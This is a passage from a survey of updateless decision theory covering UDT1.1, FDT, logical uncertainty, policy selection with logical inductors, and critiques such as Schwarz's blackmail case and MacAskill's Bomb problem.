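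UDT1 can also fail without a tie. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation shows that the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent is confident that it would have taken $10 in that case, its best choice by UDT1's calculation is to take $10 now too. It can reason this way whichever side it sees, and so end up with $10 when a policy of always taking $20 would have paid $20. An agent using UDT1.1 compares policies instead, so it takes the $20.

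*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) draws a parallel distinction between ex ante optimal strategies and evidential equilibria in games where a player may forget what she has seen or done. An ex ante optimal strategy has the highest expected utility at the outset, which is UDT1.1's standard. An information set is a set of situations the player can't tell apart. In an evidential equilibrium, she would not want to change what she does at any one information set, assuming that the change would apply throughout that set and that she would keep to her strategy everywhere else. Taking $10 on both sides of the coin is an evidential equilibrium but is not optimal.

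Dai's repair works for agents that share source code and preferences. He thought the example weakened the hope that logical correlation would lead agents with different goals to a fair outcome, since it had not been enough to coordinate an agent with its own copy.

### The argument for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein give a short argument for choosing by policy. An updating agent's responses to all possible observations amount to a policy, so an agent that chooses among all policies could choose that one and behave exactly like the updating agent. An updating agent cannot always match a policy chooser in return, because one that follows CDT or EDT will not pay Omega after seeing tails, however good the policy of paying was. They conclude that whenever the two methods lead to different behaviour, the policy chooser does better.

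If ρ is the updater's policy, the argument comes down to an inequality:

max *E*(*U* | π) ≥ *E*(*U* | ρ)

The inequality must hold because ρ is one of the policies over which the left-hand side takes the maximum. But *E* is the expectation under the agent's prior, so the inequality guarantees only that a policy chooser does at least as well *by that prior*. If the prior greatly underestimates the chance of meeting No-mega, who rewards people for being disposed to refuse Omega, the policy chooser pays Omega and ends up far poorer on average than an updater, which refuses to pay. The updater does better without any special insight, since it would refuse however common No-mega was.

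The prior also has to cover everything the agent might observe. Soares and Fallenstein take the sets of actions and observations as given. The agent must also be able to find the best policy, which is hard if it has to compare policies one by one. With two actions and an input of twenty yes-or-no answers, there are about a million possible inputs and about 2 to the power of a million policies.

Finally, the argument assumes that the world responds to what the agent would do, not to how it decides. If a being fined agents for choosing by policy, agents who update would end up richer than those who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such cases unfair because one can invent a being who rewards any procedure, including choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They think Newcomb's predictor is fair because she responds only to the choice she expects.

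Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an EDT agent facing two transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. The blindfold would put it back in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where it takes one box and gets rich. It seems wrong for a rational agent to pay to avoid free and accurate information. An agent that chooses policies doesn't need the blindfold, because it can choose a policy that ignores what it sees.

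An updater can sometimes reach the best policy because it is unsure where it is, as when a CDT agent takes one box because it might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies this idea. It counts a policy as compatible with CDT if, given the agent's beliefs about where it is and assuming it follows the policy at all other times, no act would do better than those the policy prescribes. As the paper reports, Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that in their setting every ex ante optimal policy passes this test under one rule for forming those beliefs. But worse policies can pass too, because an agent that expects itself to take the $10 elsewhere still has no reason to take the $20 here.

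### Two separate choices

UDT differs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. It does not update on observations, and it supposes that a program returns a different output, whereas CDT supposes only that one physical act is different. A case in which nobody observes anything isolates the second difference, because there is nothing to update on.

Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to its twin cooperating and treats that probability as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so it defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate. A UDT agent also cooperates, because it considers what would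 happen if the program it shares with its twin returned "cooperate". Choosing a policy instead of an action would not help the CDT agent, because the agents observe nothing before they choose.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* sets out the possibilities most clearly, with the two choices as the axes of a grid. The first axis is whether a theory updates on its observations. The second is whether it evaluates an option by conditioning on it, by tracing its physical effects, or by tracing its logical effects, which include effects on other runs of the same code. The paper identifies functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, with the updateless, logical position.

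| Theory | Updates? | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Conditioning | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Yes | Physical effects | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | Logical effects | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | No | Conditioning | One box | One box | Cooperate |
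| Updateless CDT | No | Physical effects | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | No | Logical effects | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A theory's verdict on the transparent boxes depends only on whether it updates, while its verdict on the twins depends only on how it evaluates options. Updateless EDT maximises *E*(*U* | π). Updateless CDT and FDT both maximise *E*(*U* | do(π)), but the "do" is a physical intervention for updateless CDT and a logical one for FDT.

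An agent can avoid some failures just by not updating. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent pays when it gets the letter, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million (0.004 × $150 million). An updateless EDT agent compares these averages and refuses, without having to consider logical effects.

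Updateless CDT still fails in some cases. Suppose the researcher threatens to release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is the smaller loss. Updateless CDT recommends refusing, because a policy of refusing would have kept the researcher from releasing it. But suppose he bases his prediction on a copy of the agent's original source code that he obtained long ago. The agent's policy today has no physical influence on what he concludes from the old code, so updateless CDT recommends paying. An agent that considers the logical effects of its output still refuses, because the researcher is reasoning about the same program.

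Updateless CDT's success in Newcomb's problem depends on the same issue. It takes one box because the paper's causal graph makes the agent's policy a cause of the prediction. If the graph had instead made both the policy and the prediction effects of some earlier state of the agent, updateless CDT would have taken both boxes.

### What would follow from a different output?

Experiments can show, at least in principle, what an act causes, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concedes that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would find out what depends logically on its policy. The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary correlations. The two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. In that case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer,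 but smoking itself is harmless. FDT recommends smoking because the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, while EDT recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to define logical effects through proofs. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it finds a proof for, where the proof shows that the policy would lead to the outcome being considered. When the researcher holds the old source code, the best outcome is losing nothing. The algorithm can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, so it refuses.

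The method fails because in logic a false statement implies everything. Take a program that always returns "Low", in a game where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The statement "if this program returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable because the program never returns Med. An algorithm looking for this program's best policy may therefore pick Med. The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, since a proof that it would not choose some policy could lead it to choose that policy. But it still needs proofs of definite outcomes, which are hard to find when chance is involved. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals in 2015, and two years later Yudkowsky and Soares called a closely related question perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

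Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula for FDT has the same form as UDT1. It chooses an act by intervening on the decision procedure's output for the input received, so it is also vulnerable to the two-copies problem. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, and the grid treats FDT that way. Dai's own theory is harder to classify. He meant it to be evidential, conditioning on what the program returns, which he finds simpler than drawing graphs of logical causes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* nevertheless groups UDT with FDT, because the two seem intended to recognise the same dependences.

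### Caring about oneself in particular

Most people care more about themselves than about others, and would presumably favor themselves over a copy in another room too. Philosophers call such values indexical because they depend on who, where or when the agent is. UDT cannot represent them, because its utility function takes only a list of histories and so cannot vary with the input the agent has received.

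A UDT agent can value its copies unequally. It could value copy 1's pleasure ten times as much as copy 2's, but then copy 2 would share that weighting and willingly make sacrifices for copy 1. The agent can't start caring more about copy 2 when it discovers that it *is* copy 2.

In a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai shows how indexical values make an agent disagree with its earlier self. Omega will copy an egoist and then let one copy choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the choosing copy to give the other 2 units. If she is equally likely to become either copy, that choice gives her 1 unit on average, while the selfish choice gives her 0.5. After the copying, the choosing copy takes the 1 unit for itself. The egoist would therefore want to change herself into some other kind of agent before she is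 copied.

Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The first gives it a utility function over its own perceptions. The second makes it stop caring about anybody who has not made the same observations as it has. Agents of both kinds refuse to pay Omega and have the egoist's problem. The third builds a detailed description of the agent into a fixed utility function. That would be consistent, but people are not born with such descriptions in their brains. A commenter objected that the agent needs no description because it could point to itself, much as a stored file position refers to whatever data is on the same computer. That would work for an agent with no copies, but after copying, the same pointer refers to a different individual in each copy, so the disagreement returns.

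Dai sees two ways for selfish people to become consistent. They could freeze their present values, or they could treat the influence of observation on their values as a mistake and undo it. Undoing it all the way back to the first observation would leave them with no selfishness.

Indexical values may explain some of the resistance to paying Omega. Someone who cares only about the version of herself being asked for money would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing. A UDT agent also values the $10,000 in the heads history, and gives it the same weight after seeing tails. But indexical values can't explain every disagreement between UDT and CDT. An agent that cooperates with its twin need not care about the twin, since it cooperates to get a payoff of 2 instead of 1 for itself.

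### Dai's doubts

UDT at first seemed to solve several problems, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation between twins. By September 2023, when Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he thought it had mostly uncovered new ones. He listed seven that he believed nobody had definitively solved. They include indexical values and the question of what would follow if an agent's output were different. Another is how humans could use the theory, since they can't read their own source code and so can't work out mathematically how their decisions correlate with other people's.

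He also worries about anthropic reasoning, which deals with what to believe when you don't know which observer you are. Suppose Omega makes one copy of you if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and offers every copy a bet that pays $1 on tails. If your utility function adds up the copies' winnings, you should pay up to 67 cents for the bet, as though tails had a probability of 2/3. If it averages their winnings, you should pay at most 50 cents. UDT therefore turns the dispute about probabilities into one about what to value. Dai is not sure that this is right, and asks where the values are supposed to come from.

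Other puzzles on the list concern agents that interact. One is commitment races, in which each agent tries to commit before the others. Dai also finds game theory more confusing in general for UDT agents than for CDT agents. In his example, most agents in a population follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs used for the twins, and a fraction *q* of the population following UDT, the UDT agents average 2*q* if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate whenever they are in the majority. The CDT agents defect and average 2*q* + 1. If 90% of the population follows UDT, the UDT agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8.

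A CDT agent in this population would not want to become a UDT agent, which weakens the claim that any agent would adopt UDT if it could. Defenders can reply that an agent following any theory always benefits when others think its choice will match theirs and it knows it won't. But UDT agents have no such advantage when they are in the minority, because everyone then defects and gets 1.

Dai had by then mostly stopped working on decision theory. He wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was "even on the right track".

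## Ignoring what one has learned about mathematics, since 2009

Dai had left open where an agent should get its "mathematical intuition" about what each output would lead to. With unlimited computing power, an agent could be certain of every fact it had a method for computing. A real agent has limited time, so it may know how to compute the millionth digit of pi without having done so. Until it does, it can reasonably assign a probability of one half to the digit being even. Uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent has not yet worked out is called logical uncertainty.

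When the agent computes the digit, its probabilities change, much as they do when it sees a coin land. The two kinds of learning can be hard to tell apart. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* imagines a safe that holds some fact about the world and opens with the answer to a mathematical problem. Until the agent solves the problem, not knowing the answer feels the same as not knowing what is in the safe. An agent that refuses to update on coin tosses therefore has to decide whether to refuse to update on its own calculations too, a policy called logical updatelessness.

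### Betting on a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the ten-thousandth decimal digit is 8 and that it is asking you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on learning that it was even. Later writers call this counterlogical mugging. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 before you learn the digit, as it was with the coin, but paying is worth −$100 afterwards.

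One commenter worried that Omega could look up the digit first and use the game to extract money. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the answer. Without that stipulation, the agent would need a view on how Omega picks its questions. At these stakes, paying is the better policy unless the chance of being asked for money exceeds about 99%.

A commenter on Dai's *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* (2012) gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a successor program that will face Omega. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor can. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would accept the bet should write a successor that pays. And if an agent with a good decision theory always does what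 it would have committed to doing, the AI should pay too, even after it has computed the digit.

To a fast enough computer, the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that even then, the AI would have to keep making sacrifices for the sake of a world where arithmetic came out differently.

In Dai's own example, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega finds that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it gives the paperclip AI control of a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple AI would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. If neither AI had known the digit, both would have agreed that whichever one got control should hand it to the other, because each would then have had an even chance of getting 10²⁰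 of what it wants instead of 10¹⁰. The staple AI now asks the paperclip AI to honour the deal they would have made.

One commenter noticed that learning the digit seems to make things worse whatever the digit is. The AI in control keeps its universe and gets 10¹⁰, and the other gets nothing, whereas before learning the digit, each could have expected 5 × 10¹⁹ from the deal. The commenter had first argued that the paperclip AI should keep everything, then changed sides more than once, and ended up not knowing how to think about such decisions.

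### A world that could not have existed

The case for refusing to pay is stronger here than it was with the coin. An agent that sees a coin land learns which of two possible worlds it is in, while an agent that computes a digit learns that one of the two was never possible. Another of Dai's commenters thought that a world that doesn't exist has no value to bargain over. Defenders of paying can reply that the agent once didn't know which world was impossible and would have taken the bet then. But they also have to explain why that earlier ignorance should still matter, and they can't say that the digit could have been different, as they could say of the coin.

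Omega also has more difficulty predicting the agent when the game uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails" to find out what the agent would do on tails. But an agent that computes the digit itself will get the true digit every time Omega runs it. Nesov's solution is to have Omega alter the program. The next digit of pi is 5, which is odd, so if Omega plays the game with that digit, it owes $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on even. Omega finds the part of the agent's program that reports whether the digit is odd, replaces its answer with "even", and checks whether the altered program pays.

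A commenter replied that no objective fact determines what you would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on how Omega does the surgery. An agent that knew the method could rewrite its own code to pass. Nesov answered that the difference is one of degree. The parity of a remote digit enters a program at one identifiable place, while the oddness of 1 is connected to almost everything else the program does.

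*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues that even a remote digit of pi has no single place in a sufficiently capable reasoner where Omega could alter it. The reasoner might compute pi by many methods at once, including encrypted ones and ones that check themselves for tampering. If Omega alters only the methods it can recognise, two agents that always act alike in the real world could receive different payments because one computes pi in a way that Omega misses. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair, since Omega rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the same complaint about beings who reward particular decision procedures.

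### A predictor that the agent can simulate

If counterlogical mugging were the only problem of this kind, an agent could refuse to pay without much concern. But Gary Drescher described a harder one, now known as Agent Simulates Predictor. It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate her. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she understands its decision theory well enough to reason about what it will do.

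A UDT agent simulates the predictor and so knows whether the opaque box is full. Its mathematical intuition assigns probability 1 to what it has learned, whichever output it considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so she leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate her would have treated the prediction as depending on its choice, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

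UDT handles transparent boxes well because the agent learns the contents by seeing them, and it doesn't use observations to rank policies. In Drescher's problem, the agent learns the contents by calculating, and UDT does use its calculations to rank policies. As a result, the agent loses $999,000 that it would not have lost if it had seen the contents instead.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski 2018) distinguishes Drescher's problem from counterlogical mugging. In Drescher's problem, the agent itself receives a million dollars by ignoring the calculation. Demski calls such cases "all-upside". In counterlogical mugging, the benefit goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and the claim that paying is better depends entirely on the prior. He calls such cases "mixed-upside".

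A commenter thought the contrast was less clear-cut. An agent that has simulated the predictor and found the box full could still take both boxes and have $1,001,000, so it also seems to give something up by taking only one. In the commenter's view, the difference is that an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full one, while an agent who refuses to pay Omega continues to exist and keeps its $100. Demski agreed, and added that a choice with only upside is an improvement however the probabilities shift. Paying Omega is a gamble, and a strange one when nobody can say what the right prior over mathematical facts would be.

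### Handing control to a cleverer self

Both problems suggest that the agent should choose its policy before doing the calculation. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why this is much harder than choosing a policy before seeing how a coin lands. The usual models of updateless choice assume an agent that already knows all of mathematics and learns only from observation. Its first self reasons as well as any later self, so it can specify what to do in every case, and later selves can follow the instructions without reconsidering them.

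When an agent is logically uncertain, its later selves are cleverer than its first. The first self can't list the right response to every mathematical discovery it might make, so it has to choose a complicated program and run it. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a powerful AI. The person starts in control because she designs the AI, but she may find it hard to stay in control. If the agent is never to conflict with its past, something simple enough for the first self to understand must govern all its choices, including those of its last self.

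### Choosing a policy at an early stage

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) proposes a mechanism for this kind of delegation. The mechanism uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The algorithm simulates a market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a statement is true. The price of a contract serves as the probability of its statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader within a certain limit on computing time can keep making money from them without risking ever larger losses. Such a trader could profit from any pattern of errors it could detect in the prices, so these errors disappear over time. The contract on a remote digit of pi trades at about one half until some trader has enough time to compute the digit.

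Write *P*ₙ for the market's prices at stage *n*, when the agent has to act. The agent doesn't simply take the act that looks best by those prices. It stops first at a much earlier stage *m* = *f*(*n*), where *f* is a slow-growing function such as the logarithm, and chooses a policy there:

π\* = the policy π that maximises *E*ₘ(*U* | π)

action = π\*(*P*ₙ)

Here *E*ₘ is the expected value calculated from the prices at stage *m*, and a policy is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an act. This is the updateless rule with an early market in place of the prior and a later market in place of the observation. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, an agent that acts at stage one million chooses its policy at about stage 20. At that stage, the market may not yet trade statements that mention the agent's particular problem, because they are too long. The agent instead estimates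 how well each policy does on problems for which it would choose a policy at the same stage, and the policy determines how to act on the details.

In counterlogical mugging, the early market prices "the digit is even" at about one half, so the agent chooses a policy of paying. It still pays after the later market has computed the digit. In Drescher's problem, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The early market's prices can't yet reflect what the predictor will predict, but they can come to reflect that one-boxing policies go with full boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the agent can gain about $50 more by one-boxing just over 95% of the time than by always one-boxing.

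The agent also tries a random policy now and then. Without these experiments, it could wrongly believe that a good policy was bad, never try it, and so never discover the mistake. But the experiments create a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if it crosses as one of its experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the early market had a proof that crossing leads to 0. The agent would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, so it never crosses except as an experiment. Slowing down *f* only postpones this. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

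### Too early and too late

Everything else depends on *f*. The agent has to choose its policy after the market's prices reflect how the game works but before they reflect the value of the digit.

| When the agent chooses its policy | What the market knows | What the agent does when asked for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Neither the digit nor how the game works | Whatever its mistakes about the game recommend |
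| In between | How the game works, but not the digit | Pays (worth $4,950 by the early prices) |
| Too late | How the game works, and that the digit is even | Refuses |

In this game, an agent chooses "too late" if it chooses after the market's probability that the digit is even, *p*, has risen above 100/101. Paying is worth $10,000 × (1 − *p*) − $100 × *p*, which is negative above that threshold. An agent that is 99.9% sure the digit is even values paying at −$89.90 and refuses.

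Many early mistakes are harmless, because the policy can consult the later prices. If the early prices are wrong about tomorrow's weather but the early market treats later prices as more reliable, the agent will choose a policy of taking an umbrella when the later prices indicate rain. The harmful mistakes are about how the agent's policy in one case affects what happens to it in another. Suppose the agent has not yet worked out what the program describing its world contains, and the early prices give more than a 33% chance that it contains No-mega, who rewards people for being disposed to refuse Omega. The agent chooses a policy of refusing. By the time Omega appears, the later prices reflect that the program never contained No-mega, but the agent's policy is still to refuse. The agent loses by the standard of any competent prior, and this time the prior was wrong only because the agent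 had not thought for long enough.

Demski acknowledges the trade-off. With a slower *f*, the agent pays Omega even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but its policies take longer to become sensible. He calls policy selection "a dirty trick" that gives no guidance on choosing *f*.

His example of a mugging over whether a large number is prime shows how delicate the choice can be. Suppose the number has about a hundred digits. If it is prime, Omega pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid $100 if it were not. Roughly one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, or one in 115 if we leave out even numbers, and one in 77 if we also leave out multiples of 3.

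| What the agent has checked | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is not divisible by 2 | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| Nor by 3 | 1 in 77 | +$31 |
| A full test shows it is not prime | 0 | −$100 |

So whether the agent should pay depends on whether it tried dividing by 3 before it chose its policy. The coin case had an obvious moment for choosing, before the toss, but here every line of the table represents a moment before some further calculation, and nothing marks any of them as the right one for choosing a policy.

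Using a different kind of inductor doesn't remove the difficulty. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a model that is uncertain which mathematical theory it is dealing with. A powerful version of this model assigns high probability to simple patterns continuing. The digits of pi follow a short rule, and a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer one. The model therefore already assigns high probability to the true digits, so it has no ignorance of them on which to base a policy.

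An agent also needs some idea of how hard the digit is to compute. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* modelled the mugging with agents that search for proofs, and found that an agent too weak to prove what the digit is also cannot prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it cannot rule out that the answer is a few steps away. Demski replied that an inductor could learn from experience which digits tend to be hard, and the commenter agreed that he might be right.

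### The search for a stopping point

Since policies are programs, an early market could choose one that computes for longer before deciding. Choosing early would then seem to have no drawback, because waiting is one of the options. Demski considered this approach in 2019 and found that it requires too much of the early market, whose prices would have to reflect how poor its own beliefs were. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early prices. Ideally, early beliefs would already allow for everything that later calculation might reveal, but nobody had found such beliefs.

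He had also come to doubt that policy selection could explain how updateless agents coordinate. To cooperate, each agent has to predict the other, and the usual accounts of how agents learn to do this involve playing a game many times, if only in imagination. Learning this way means updating on mathematical facts, so an agent that settles its policy beforehand does so without having learned to predict the other.

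Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested adding a layer, so that a very early stage decides how a fairly early stage should choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent against learning too much but give more power to the least informed stage. He considers the general problem unsolvable. The agent must choose after learning enough but before learning too much, and it could identify that moment only if it already knew which information it needed. It would have to find that out by thinking, or be lucky in its prior. Demski would rather look for a rule that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. He warns that too much updatelessness could hand control of an AI to beings we don't think exist, while too little could forfeit valuable cooperation.

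*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a more definite rule, that an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. In its example, if a bit is 1, Omega pays $2 to agents who would have paid $1 if it were 0. The agent may first look at another bit, which matches this one 75% of the time. An agent willing to pay regardless gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks first, and is willing to pay only if the other bit is 1, gains 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

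Looking helps because Omega keeps the other bit fixed when it asks what the agent would have done. If Omega changed that bit too, the agent should choose before looking. The rule therefore gives an exact answer when the agent knows what Omega holds fixed, but with digits of pi, that depends on how Omega constructs the counterfactual, which was the original problem.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers agents that turn themselves into updateless agents at some point. Such an agent can use the mathematical beliefs it had at that moment, but the moment may come before it understood much or after it had learned things it would have done better to ignore.

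The simplest proposal, made in the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), is that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto objected that the distinction between the two kinds of information is not sharp, and that other agents might gain by ignoring it. The commenter was not persuaded by the first point, and accepted that the agent would lose in a world full of counterlogical muggings, but thought such muggings were probably rare. This agent would also take both boxes from any predictor it could simulate, unless it had committed beforehand to taking only one.

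Commenting on the same essay, Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent can learn anything and responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so he rejected the picture of it as afraid to learn. Soto agreed with this description but argued that the past self has to decide which later discoveries its actions should depend on, and that past selves with different priors will decide differently.

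## The objection that the agent knowingly harms itself, since 2018

An updateless agent can act against its interests even when its prior is correct and the mathematics is easy. Critics of FDT have described cases in which the agent knows exactly what each option will lead to and takes the worse one, because planning to take it looked better before the agent had this information.

### Refusing a blackmailer

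In a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation.

Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. He finds this irrelevant once you have received the threat, because you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

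He doesn't say exactly how reliable the blackmailer is, and the updateless recommendation depends on that reliability. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000. The blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else, and he misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of refusers.

| Demand | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing | Refusing is better ex ante if he errs less often than |
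|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.99 | $10,000 | about once in a million |
| $100,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 | once in eleven |

An updateless agent would therefore pay this blackmailer the $1 he demands. If he demanded $100,000, it would refuse, and this policy would save it a lot of money on average. But one in a hundred agents with this policy is threatened anyway, and loses $1,000,000 when it could have paid $100,000 instead.

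Schwarz points out that FDT reaches its advice to refuse in an odd way. We normally evaluate an act by considering what would happen if the agent performed it. FDT instead rates refusing highly because of situations in which nobody threatens the agent and there is nothing to refuse. He also admits that calling the advice insane, as he does, is not much of an objection. Neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

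### Profitable dispositions

Schwarz accepts that being disposed to refuse blackmail can benefit someone. In another of his examples, Stormy knows an embarrassing secret of Donald's. If he refused to pay and exposed her as a blackmailer, his secret would come out too. They would both suffer, and he would lose more than the hush money, so a rational Donald pays. Stormy can work this out, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone. Donald would therefore be better off with a disposition to refuse, but Schwarz, drawing the same distinction as Parfit, thinks this doesn't make it rational to refuse once she has made the threat.

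Schwarz suggests that an agent could get the same benefit by having different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, refusing is the best act by his own values, and CDT recommends it. A designer who wanted an agent to do well in a world like ours could give it CDT along with some pride and some concern for other people. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

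The proud agent and the updateless agent respond differently to a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting their responses. Refusing him deters nothing, so the updateless agent pays to avoid ruin, while the proud agent refuses and accepts ruin. Pride is therefore a cruder way to protect one's money and reputation. It also doesn't settle what an agent without pride should do when threatened.

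Schwarz gives a further example, Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he highly values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have done so, and the man would not exist. So under FDT he should have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

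Suppose the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0, and that his father would have had children anyway if he hadn't followed FDT. The policy of having children is then better ex ante if the man is more than 40% confident that his father followed FDT. A commenter pointed out that the father would have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back, so every generation would have made itself miserable. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A defender could reply that more of them exist, but this is an advantage only if people lose something by never being born.

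### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each of its acts should choose the act with the highest utility. Such an agent does not need to calculate expected utility. He regards the principle as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and offers a case in which FDT violates it.

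You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are happy, you are the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

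Let *D* be the dollar loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. For simplicity, suppose you take the same box whatever you see.

| Plan | If the predictor is right | If she errs | Expected loss ex ante | Loss once you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | *D* | *D* ÷ 10²⁴ | *D* |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If *D* is the dollar value you place on avoiding the fire, taking Left is the better plan ex ante when *D* ÷ 10²⁴ is less than $100. That holds for any *D* below $10²⁶, roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. If *D* is $10 billion, the plan has an expected cost of a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar. You could reject the plan by holding that no sum of money justifies any risk of burning to death, but that principle would also rule out driving across town to collect $100, because driving carries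 some of that risk too.

By the time you act, the risk has become a certainty because you can see the bomb. You know that Left will kill you and Right will cost you $100. Taking Left would prove the predictor wrong but gain you nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

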